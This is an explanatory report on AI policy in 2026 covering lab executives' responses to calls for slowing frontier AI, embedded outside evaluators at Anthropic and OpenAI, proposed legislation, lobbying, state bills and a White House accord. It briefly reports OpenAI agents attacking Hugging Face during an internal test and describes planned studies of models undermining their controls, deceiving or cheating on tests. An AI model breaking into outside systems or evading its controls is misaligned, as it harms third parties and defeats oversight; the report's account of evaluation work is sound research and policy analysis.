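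### What each executive accepted

Huamani collected the main replies for the Associated Press four days after the essay appeared:

| Person | What he accepted | What he rejected or questioned | Commitment in his reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress slower than it could be, evaluators, cooperation between labs | Stopping | Employee-like access for evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | The essay as a whole ("Dario is right") | Officials' ability to judge which models are safe to release | None |
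| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction | The details, which he said "need working through" | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing" and the idea of evaluators | Control by "a handful of entities" | None |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | The aim of developing advanced AI safely | Treating models like people, as he thinks Anthropic does | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each lab's duty to train at a safe pace | A coordinated slowdown | None |
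| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Each company pacing itself until its product is ready | New laws, and any conflict between speed and safety | None |

News reports on the replies often failed to distinguish between endorsing a phrase, endorsing a plan, and making a commitment. Musk endorsed a phrase in three words, without saying whether xAI would accept evaluators or join an agreement. Hassabis went slightly further by approving the plan's direction, but competitors can agree on a direction for years while they argue about details. Nadella approved one specific step without saying that Microsoft would take it. Only Altman made a promise that outsiders could later check.

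Altman also explained what he meant by pacing. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) A lab following his version does its safety work and accepts whatever delay results, while a lab following Amodei's bolder version deliberately slows down and waits for safety research to catch up. The difference would matter if safety work came to require little time or money, because Altman's version would then cause hardly any delay. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, adds that Altman had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google.

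In an interview that summer, Musk had suggested a different arrangement, in which competitors would review each new model for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep each other honest. They would probably find real problems, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate them, since any delay would help their own products. A company that lets rivals examine an unreleased model also risks giving away its methods. A neutral referee, possibly Hassabis's standards body, would have to settle the disputes.

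Nadella objected to a small group of companies leading the effort, and wanted other countries, other fields and academics to take part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same issue from outside the industry. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had left room for governments in steps two and three, but the only step in operation that autumn let the companies choose their own inspectors.

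Suleyman disagreed about what makes AI dangerous. He objected to Anthropic treating Claude as something like a person, which he thought made the risks worse. He wrote that controlling something more capable than all of humanity was already hard enough. Going slower would do little to address his objection, since a lab could take twice as long to train a model and still encourage it to think of itself as a person.

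### Two refusals

Zuckerberg and Huang argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. Zuckerberg wrote on X that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models do harm, and that every lab can take the time it needs without an agreement. Huang said that market forces were enough and that the country needed no new laws. He thought companies did not have to choose between innovation and safety.

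Some evidence supports them. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without a treaty, a new law or a promise from anyone else to do the same. This shows that a lab can slow down alone for at least a few weeks, contrary to the usual claim that competition makes it impossible.

But OpenAI already had these incentives in July, and its agents still broke into another company. Customers can refuse to buy a model that works badly, but Hugging Face was harmed by OpenAI's internal test of models. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only after the damage is done. If the damage reached the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei fears, a lawsuit could bankrupt the lab responsible and leave most victims without compensation. So liability should be better at deterring moderate harm than at deterring companies from taking a small chance of enormous harm.

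Both men also used Amodei's vocabulary. Zuckerberg wrote that each lab should "move at the pace required to train its models safely", and Huang wanted each company to pace itself until it was confident in what it was releasing. Huang meant the speed of releases, whereas Amodei was worried about training and the use of new models inside the labs. After September, a company could say it favoured pacing and mean only that it didn't ship unfinished products.

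### What became of the evaluators

By early December, evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreements with four organisations. Reuters had reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

On 14 October, METR published its own terms, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access or redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

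| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Organisations | METR, with more limited roles for SecureBio and Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Known size and length | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months, and a six-week pilot for Transluce |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Each organisation sees what its agreed topic requires |
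| Rules on publishing | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Rules vary, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information |

Anthropic came closer to the original promise. According to Reuters, METR's staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. However, these terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would have the victim of the July attack help inspect a competing lab.

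METR published its first report under this arrangement on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, citing TechCrunch, says METR found that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had almost doubled over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

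Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason for anyone who believes in pacing, since publishing faster research methods would speed up everyone, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where experts could disagree.

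OpenAI divided the work by topic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone could spot it in the models' written reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

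These are useful projects, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. But they fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee is unlikely to speak freely.

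Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and approved of OpenAI's choice of organisations. But he thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

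OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The point about standards is partly fair, because everyone involved is still inventing the practice. But METR had published its terms a month earlier, and Anthropic had already accepted an arrangement closer to those terms. OpenAI could have matched that arrangement, as Altman had promised to do. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

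Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as the promise the company was keeping and didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord, a voluntary agreement from late September under which companies accept outside assessment, requires less than the pledge. If other companies also measure themselves against the accord, it will have replaced Altman's pledge without anyone openly breaking that pledge.

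Both programmes give evaluators less independence than bank supervisors have. A bank can't choose its government supervisor, end the supervision after four months, or decide which staff the supervisor may meet. Anthropic does require that its evaluators hold no shares in the company, but both labs picked their own evaluators, and an organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

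### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of about 4,000 words for a law that would cover only frontier companies. He again rejected a pause, and listed five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the dangers of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It publicly discloses serious incidents and shares the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators.
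2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine each model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. An agency could extend the wait.
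5. **Pacing.** A company can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until its safety measures have improved to match.

The second principle partly repeats an earlier proposal by Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June on his call for mandatory testing. The veto he proposed then covered only releases, while the November version also covers training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which attacks the plan, notes that testers would also try to get past a company's protections for its model weights and research secrets.

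Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, called the speed limit the essay's most novel idea. The limit targets recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab would need 12 months to build its next model with the AI tools it has, and a new model would double the speed of that work. If the lab uses the new model at once, it needs six months. If it has to wait 90 days before using it, it does three months of work at the old speed and the remaining nine months' worth in four and a half, for a total of seven and a half months. The 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by about 45 days.

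If the new model instead made research ten times as fast, the lab would finish in 1.2 months without the wait and 3.9 months with it. This delay of about 81 days would more than triple the time between models. The rule therefore slows a lab only slightly when AI gives researchers modest help, and much more when AI does most of the research, the situation Amodei fears. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would delay the next model by a week in the first example and by less than two weeks in the second.

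The rule has weaknesses. It applies to a "much more capable" model, so a lab might avoid it by making many small improvements instead of one big one. It also exempts safety work, which can be hard to separate from other research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer but also makes it a better research assistant. The fourth principle depends on the third, because somebody inside the lab would have to check.

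The fifth principle would slow companies most, and Amodei gave the least detail about it. Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but proposed no values. Such thresholds work only if people can agree on how to measure capability. Amodei praised OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common standard. A model that predicts text better is generally more capable, but perplexity wouldn't measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

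Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the new rules. He partly agrees with Zuckerberg about liability. Amodei considers it necessary but insufficient, whereas Zuckerberg treats it as one reason a coordinated slowdown isn't needed.

### The reception of the second essay

Mowshowitz supported Amodei on state laws and liability, but doubted that the first three principles would force anyone to behave differently. He pointed out that the major labs already test their models and invite outside testers, and that a company that wants to game a risk report probably can. He wanted Anthropic to explain how the rules would be enforced. The government's power to block training would provide a means of enforcement if Congress passed it, though officials would still need the expertise and courage to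 use it against a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Mowshowitz also wanted a clearer answer from Amodei on pausing. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first objection. If the other two are enough for him, his disagreement with people who want to stop doesn't depend on China, and he could say so. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei is confident that companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

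Some politicians thought the plan far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* judged it more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, but quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who replied the same night that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Bernie Sanders have a bill to do that. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI wrote that Anthropic's lobbyists were working for minimal oversight, despite the proposals in its chief executive's essays.

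Within hours, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published an alternative plan to limit superintelligence through standards that companies would agree among themselves. Diario TI points out that the plan gave the government no specific role, although OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules in September. The timing suggests they wrote it before reading Amodei's essay. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, a month before a new Congress with Democratic majorities was due to take over.

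### Which parts of the framing spread

The general idea of slowing down probably didn't come from Amodei. Before his essay appeared, the employees' letter in July had used the phrase "pacing the frontier", and OpenAI had discussed slowing or stopping. His influence is clearer in the proposal to give evaluators "employee-like access", which Altman adopted on the day Amodei published it. Outside pressure after the Hugging Face attack can explain why OpenAI invited inspectors, but not why Altman used Amodei's unusual wording to describe them.

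In Entman's terms, Amodei's description of the problem spread furthest. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella accepted that AI could escape human control. Casar and Sanders take the danger at least as seriously, but they want a ban. Anthis and colleagues warned that investors might hear a message about superintelligence and miss the part about regulation. Lawmakers can be just as selective, and a chief executive who says his industry is becoming dangerous can't stop them from going beyond the remedy he prefers.

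Amodei's claim that competition causes much of the danger met the most resistance. Zuckerberg and Huang think companies are careful because they want to sell good products and avoid lawsuits. Their views on competition determine what each of them wants from the government, since an antitrust waiver or a speed limit would be unnecessary if competition already made AI safer.

Labs adopted the remedy only where it required little of them. Evaluators needed some office space and staff time and might embarrass a lab, and even then OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. A shared limit on training would have required far more, and none of the executives who replied in September committed his company to one.

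## How do governments adopt or reject the companies' arguments?

In September 2026 most lab leaders agreed that people might lose control of AI, but on little else. Governments can impose limits that no company will accept on its own, though officials depend on the labs for much of what they know about AI. Since 2023 governments have adopted some of the companies' arguments and rejected others, and a few politicians have used the labs' warnings to demand more than any lab wants.

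### How companies reach officials

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that no company wanted. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and counted how many interviews named each channel of influence as important:

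| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives use meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic influence | Companies give researchers money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Control of information | Companies withhold some facts and publicise flattering ones | 9 |
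| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and like to be near famous executives | 7 |
| Media | Companies influence press coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

Through agenda-setting, companies can keep officials from considering some remedies before anyone drafts a rule. Interviewees said that companies warned policymakers about losing an "arms race" with China, presented safety and innovation as opposites, and offered their own safety policies as a model for regulation. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better.

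The counts reflect the experts' worries, not how well each channel works. The researchers had shown the experts a list of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers. None of the 17 interviews was with someone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and only two were with people from government. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors.

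The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies will shape any new statutes Congress writes for them, so courts should rely on general laws against fraud and harm, which no AI company wrote. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, so this approach offers little help against the dangers that worry the labs.

A more recent study examined news coverage of large international AI events. The researchers found 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to those in the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles record public campaigns well but private meetings poorly, so the study probably misses much of what Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

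In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They gathered public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After discarding short, duplicate and unreadable comments, they used a language model to identify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

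In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

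The study also says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures contradict this. Businesses produced about 16% of the works they cited in that part of the analysis, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses differed in that 64% of their references to their own work were to preprints. The study didn't examine whether any comment changed a rule. Companies may put little effort into citations because they have better ways to reach officials.

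### Senators and their witnesses

Companies present their arguments to government partly by testifying before Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She counts ten witnesses from the technology industry, but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another. She finds that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are defending American values.

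Some senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but current systems couldn't. In July, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat, alongside things AI could already do, such as screening X-rays.

Other parallels are weaker evidence of influence. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. The phrase is common enough that both men could have picked it up anywhere.

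Witnesses also made two incompatible arguments about China. Dally wanted senators to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead, on the reasoning that rules would help China win. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned them against copying China's state-driven regulation. These arguments conflict because, if strict rules make a country lose the race, China's own rules should make it less of a threat to the American lead.

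Blumenthal dismissed the pause that some experts had requested, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. But in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the most advanced models. Leach therefore goes too far in taking these remarks as proof that Blumenthal had ruled out any law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI development.

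### Altman asks for a licence, then against one

At the May hearing, Altman had proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal is the clearest case of senators adopting a lab's remedy as well as its warnings, but Congress never passed it.

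Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would hurt America in the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". He now preferred a light federal framework and thought the industry should work out standards before the government imposed any.

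Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and a person can support licensing while opposing a badly designed version of it. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman didn't defend the licensing he had proposed to the Senate in 2023. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company was again asking for mandatory national requirements.

Each position suited its audience, a Democratic chairman who wanted rules in 2023 and a Republican one who wanted to remove them in 2025. This suggests that politicians also influence what companies are willing to request. It would also explain why OpenAI's support for regulation gave Congress so little guidance, since that support was strongest when lawmakers already wanted to regulate.

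### Too new to regulate

Companies can also slow regulation by saying that the science isn't ready. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes this as one of several ways safety work may steer governments away from binding rules. The paper is a conceptual analysis that compares how companies describe a technology with the effect it could have on regulation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of assessing AI risks was "nascent". In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

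Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies but too immature to write into law. The companies then help fund work on better tests at universities and government institutes, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and legislation seem less urgent. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, often kept private both its test results and whether companies had acted on them.

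A safety test can be good enough to guide an engineer and still be too crude to decide who pays a fine, so the two claims are compatible. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety tests are useless, or show that any official dropped a rule because of such tests. Their argument is most useful for asking anyone who says it is too early to legislate what evidence would justify legislating. Amodei gave an answer in 2026, when he said the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview justified binding rules.

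Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials the previous year, while the AI Act was still a draft. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 wasn't itself one, though customers could use it in risky ways. Altman had just been touring world capitals to call for AI regulation when Time published the lobbying documents.

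OpenAI got part of what it wanted in the final EU AI Act of 2024, which doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default but gives their developers separate duties, which are stricter for the most powerful models. Yew and Judge describe a similar success for Google, which had asked in 2021 for open-source software to fall outside the Act. The law exempts much of it, though not if someone sells it as a high-risk system. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently named Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for an exemption that would help Mistral, which he had co-founded.

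European lawmakers had good reasons to distinguish a model from its uses, and they regulated the models despite the lobbying, so none of this proves regulatory capture. But officials heard from companies far more than from anyone else. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered AI meetings held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry.

### Two California bills

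California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose negligence led to a disaster. SB 53, from 2025, left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability, and instead required companies to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

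| Company | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and said Congress should regulate instead | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI |

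Google also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. In the last week of August 2024, as legislators passed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts such agreements with SB 1047, which large parts of the industry fought "with all their might". That description fits OpenAI well but Anthropic less well, since Anthropic ended up cautiously favourable after legislators made many of the changes it had requested, including dropping a new state agency from the bill.

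Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss a smaller model doing something dangerous. He rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that California should leave the matter to Congress, and said a state law might well be warranted if it followed the evidence. His emphasis on evidence was closer to Amodei's point that the science was immature.

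He then asked a group of academics to study the question, and their report became the basis of SB 53. The companies had less to object to this time, because most large labs already published a safety framework. One interviewee had told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to adopt their existing practices, so that competitors would have to meet the same standard.

Both sides claimed that Californians agreed with them about SB 1047. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It found 59% in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a new agency and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats".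 It found 28% in favour and 46% against.

Few respondents in either poll could have known much about the bill, so they were mainly judging the description they were given. The Chamber's description was more misleading, since a bill limited to models costing over $100 million would rarely affect a small startup. The AI Policy Institute's description left out the cost to developers. Newsom could have used either poll to justify his decision.

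### Washington against the states

Companies that lose in a state legislature can ask the federal government for preemption, a federal law or order that prevents states from making their own rules on a subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The company argued that developers couldn't keep up with hundreds of different state bills.

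In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering federal safety rules in return. Amodei publicly opposed the plan as too blunt, while Andreessen Horowitz supported preempting state laws. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners also objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's opposition alone can't explain such a lopsided vote. Senators from both parties had constituents who wanted protection from deepfakes and harmful chatbots, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

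Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so much of the pressure was political. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, citing Axios, says Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

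In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such policies that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules, because it will then dominate AI. He argues that real security needs stronger rules. His account fits Trump's 2025 policies well, but he applies it to many policymakers worldwide since 2022, and in that time the European Union passed the AI Act and California passed SB 53.

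States have kept passing AI laws. By October 2026, Illinois required safety audits and California had created a system for approving AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of recent policy, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A year earlier, California legislators had dropped audits, among other provisions, from their bill.

### The White House Accord

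By mid-2026 the Trump administration no longer opposed all federal oversight of frontier models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine such models before release, apparently because of the risk of cyberattacks. Platformer called this a Biden-era idea that Trump's own officials had once mocked. The change came soon after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, so the labs may have influenced Trump more by building a dangerous model than by what they said about the danger.

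On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to settle how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint was reasonable, because they couldn't comment on rules they hadn't seen. Private meetings also leave no public comments for researchers such as Tran and colleagues to count.

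On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's call for pacing, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The single page commits each company to four things:

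1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

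The fullest quotations from the text are in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They make it possible to compare the Accord with what lab leaders had proposed that summer and autumn:

| Proposal | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: each lab is responsible for its own safe pace | "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" |
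| Amodei: evaluators with access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Amodei: limits on the rate of progress, with an antitrust waiver | Regular meetings on safety standards, but no limit and no waiver |
| Hassabis: a standards body that tests models | Standards agreed among the companies, but no new body |
| OpenAI: mandatory national requirements | A remark that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later |

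Trump accepted outside checks but left out the slowdown. Zuckerberg got the most, since the Accord is based on his principle and sets no coordinated pace. He called it "a significant positive step". Huang, who had said that the country needed no new laws, could sign it without changing his position. The text Amodei signed contains a weaker form of the first part of his plan and nothing about speed.

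The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it creates no legal duties. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

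Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The promise to monitor models during training is more valuable, because it covers the period before release, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The plan for regular meetings could also expose the companies to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Amodei had asked for a government waiver because of this risk. Without one, each lab's lawyers have a reason to keep any discussion of speed out of the meetings.

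On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. He wanted it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The FRONTIER Act would turn several of the Accord's ideas into law, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. Congress was still considering the bill in late October, so the companies' promises remained voluntary at the federal level.

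### Beijing's answer

American officials often reject limits on the grounds that China would ignore them. China's government, by contrast, used its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 to oppose exclusive groups of countries and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials have long called American chip controls a product of "Cold War" thinking. Amodei's plan for pacing depends on those controls to preserve an American lead.

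In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. China would benefit from easier access to advanced chips, so his position is as self-interested as that of Nvidia, which also opposes chip controls. But Li could reasonably complain that a plan to slow down together begins by restricting only one side.

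China also regulates AI more than its American critics often admit. Since August 2023, it has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, including security assessments for those that could influence public opinion. The rules are largely about political control of content, so they offer little reassurance about superintelligence. But Chinese companies have remained close competitors under this heavy regulation, which weakens the claim that any American rule would let China win the race.

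The United States and China have reached at least one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to reveal anything or accept inspectors, which made the agreement easier to reach than a limit on AI training would be.

### Voters and the ban bill

Access to the White House doesn't give companies control over voters' opinions of AI. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question included the tradeoff with speed, so the result is more convincing than one from a simple question about safety. But it also combined AI safety with data security, so some people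 who favored rules may have been worried about stolen personal data and had no opinion on superintelligence.

By the elections of November 2026, AI had become a local issue as well. In an exit poll, most voters said that AI and data centres mattered to their decision, but the poll asked about both together. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could give the same answer as someone afraid of human extinction. The Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress, therefore have good evidence that voters are unhappy with the AI industry, but not that they want a particular limit on training.

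Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. They accept the labs' years of warnings about its danger, but their proposal goes further than any lab has asked. The idea of a ban came from campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, which promoted a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

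The Institute's own poll that month found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, or should never be developed. The poll supports stricter rules than the Accord's, but it doesn't show a majority for a permanent ban, because the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe. Amodei's proposal to forbid training above certain capabilities until safety measures catch up might satisfy many of them.

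Under Casar's wording, "AI too powerful for humans to control", a lab could insist that it can control its next model, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe it before the model exists. The government would need inspectors and a test, as it would under Amodei's plan. Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

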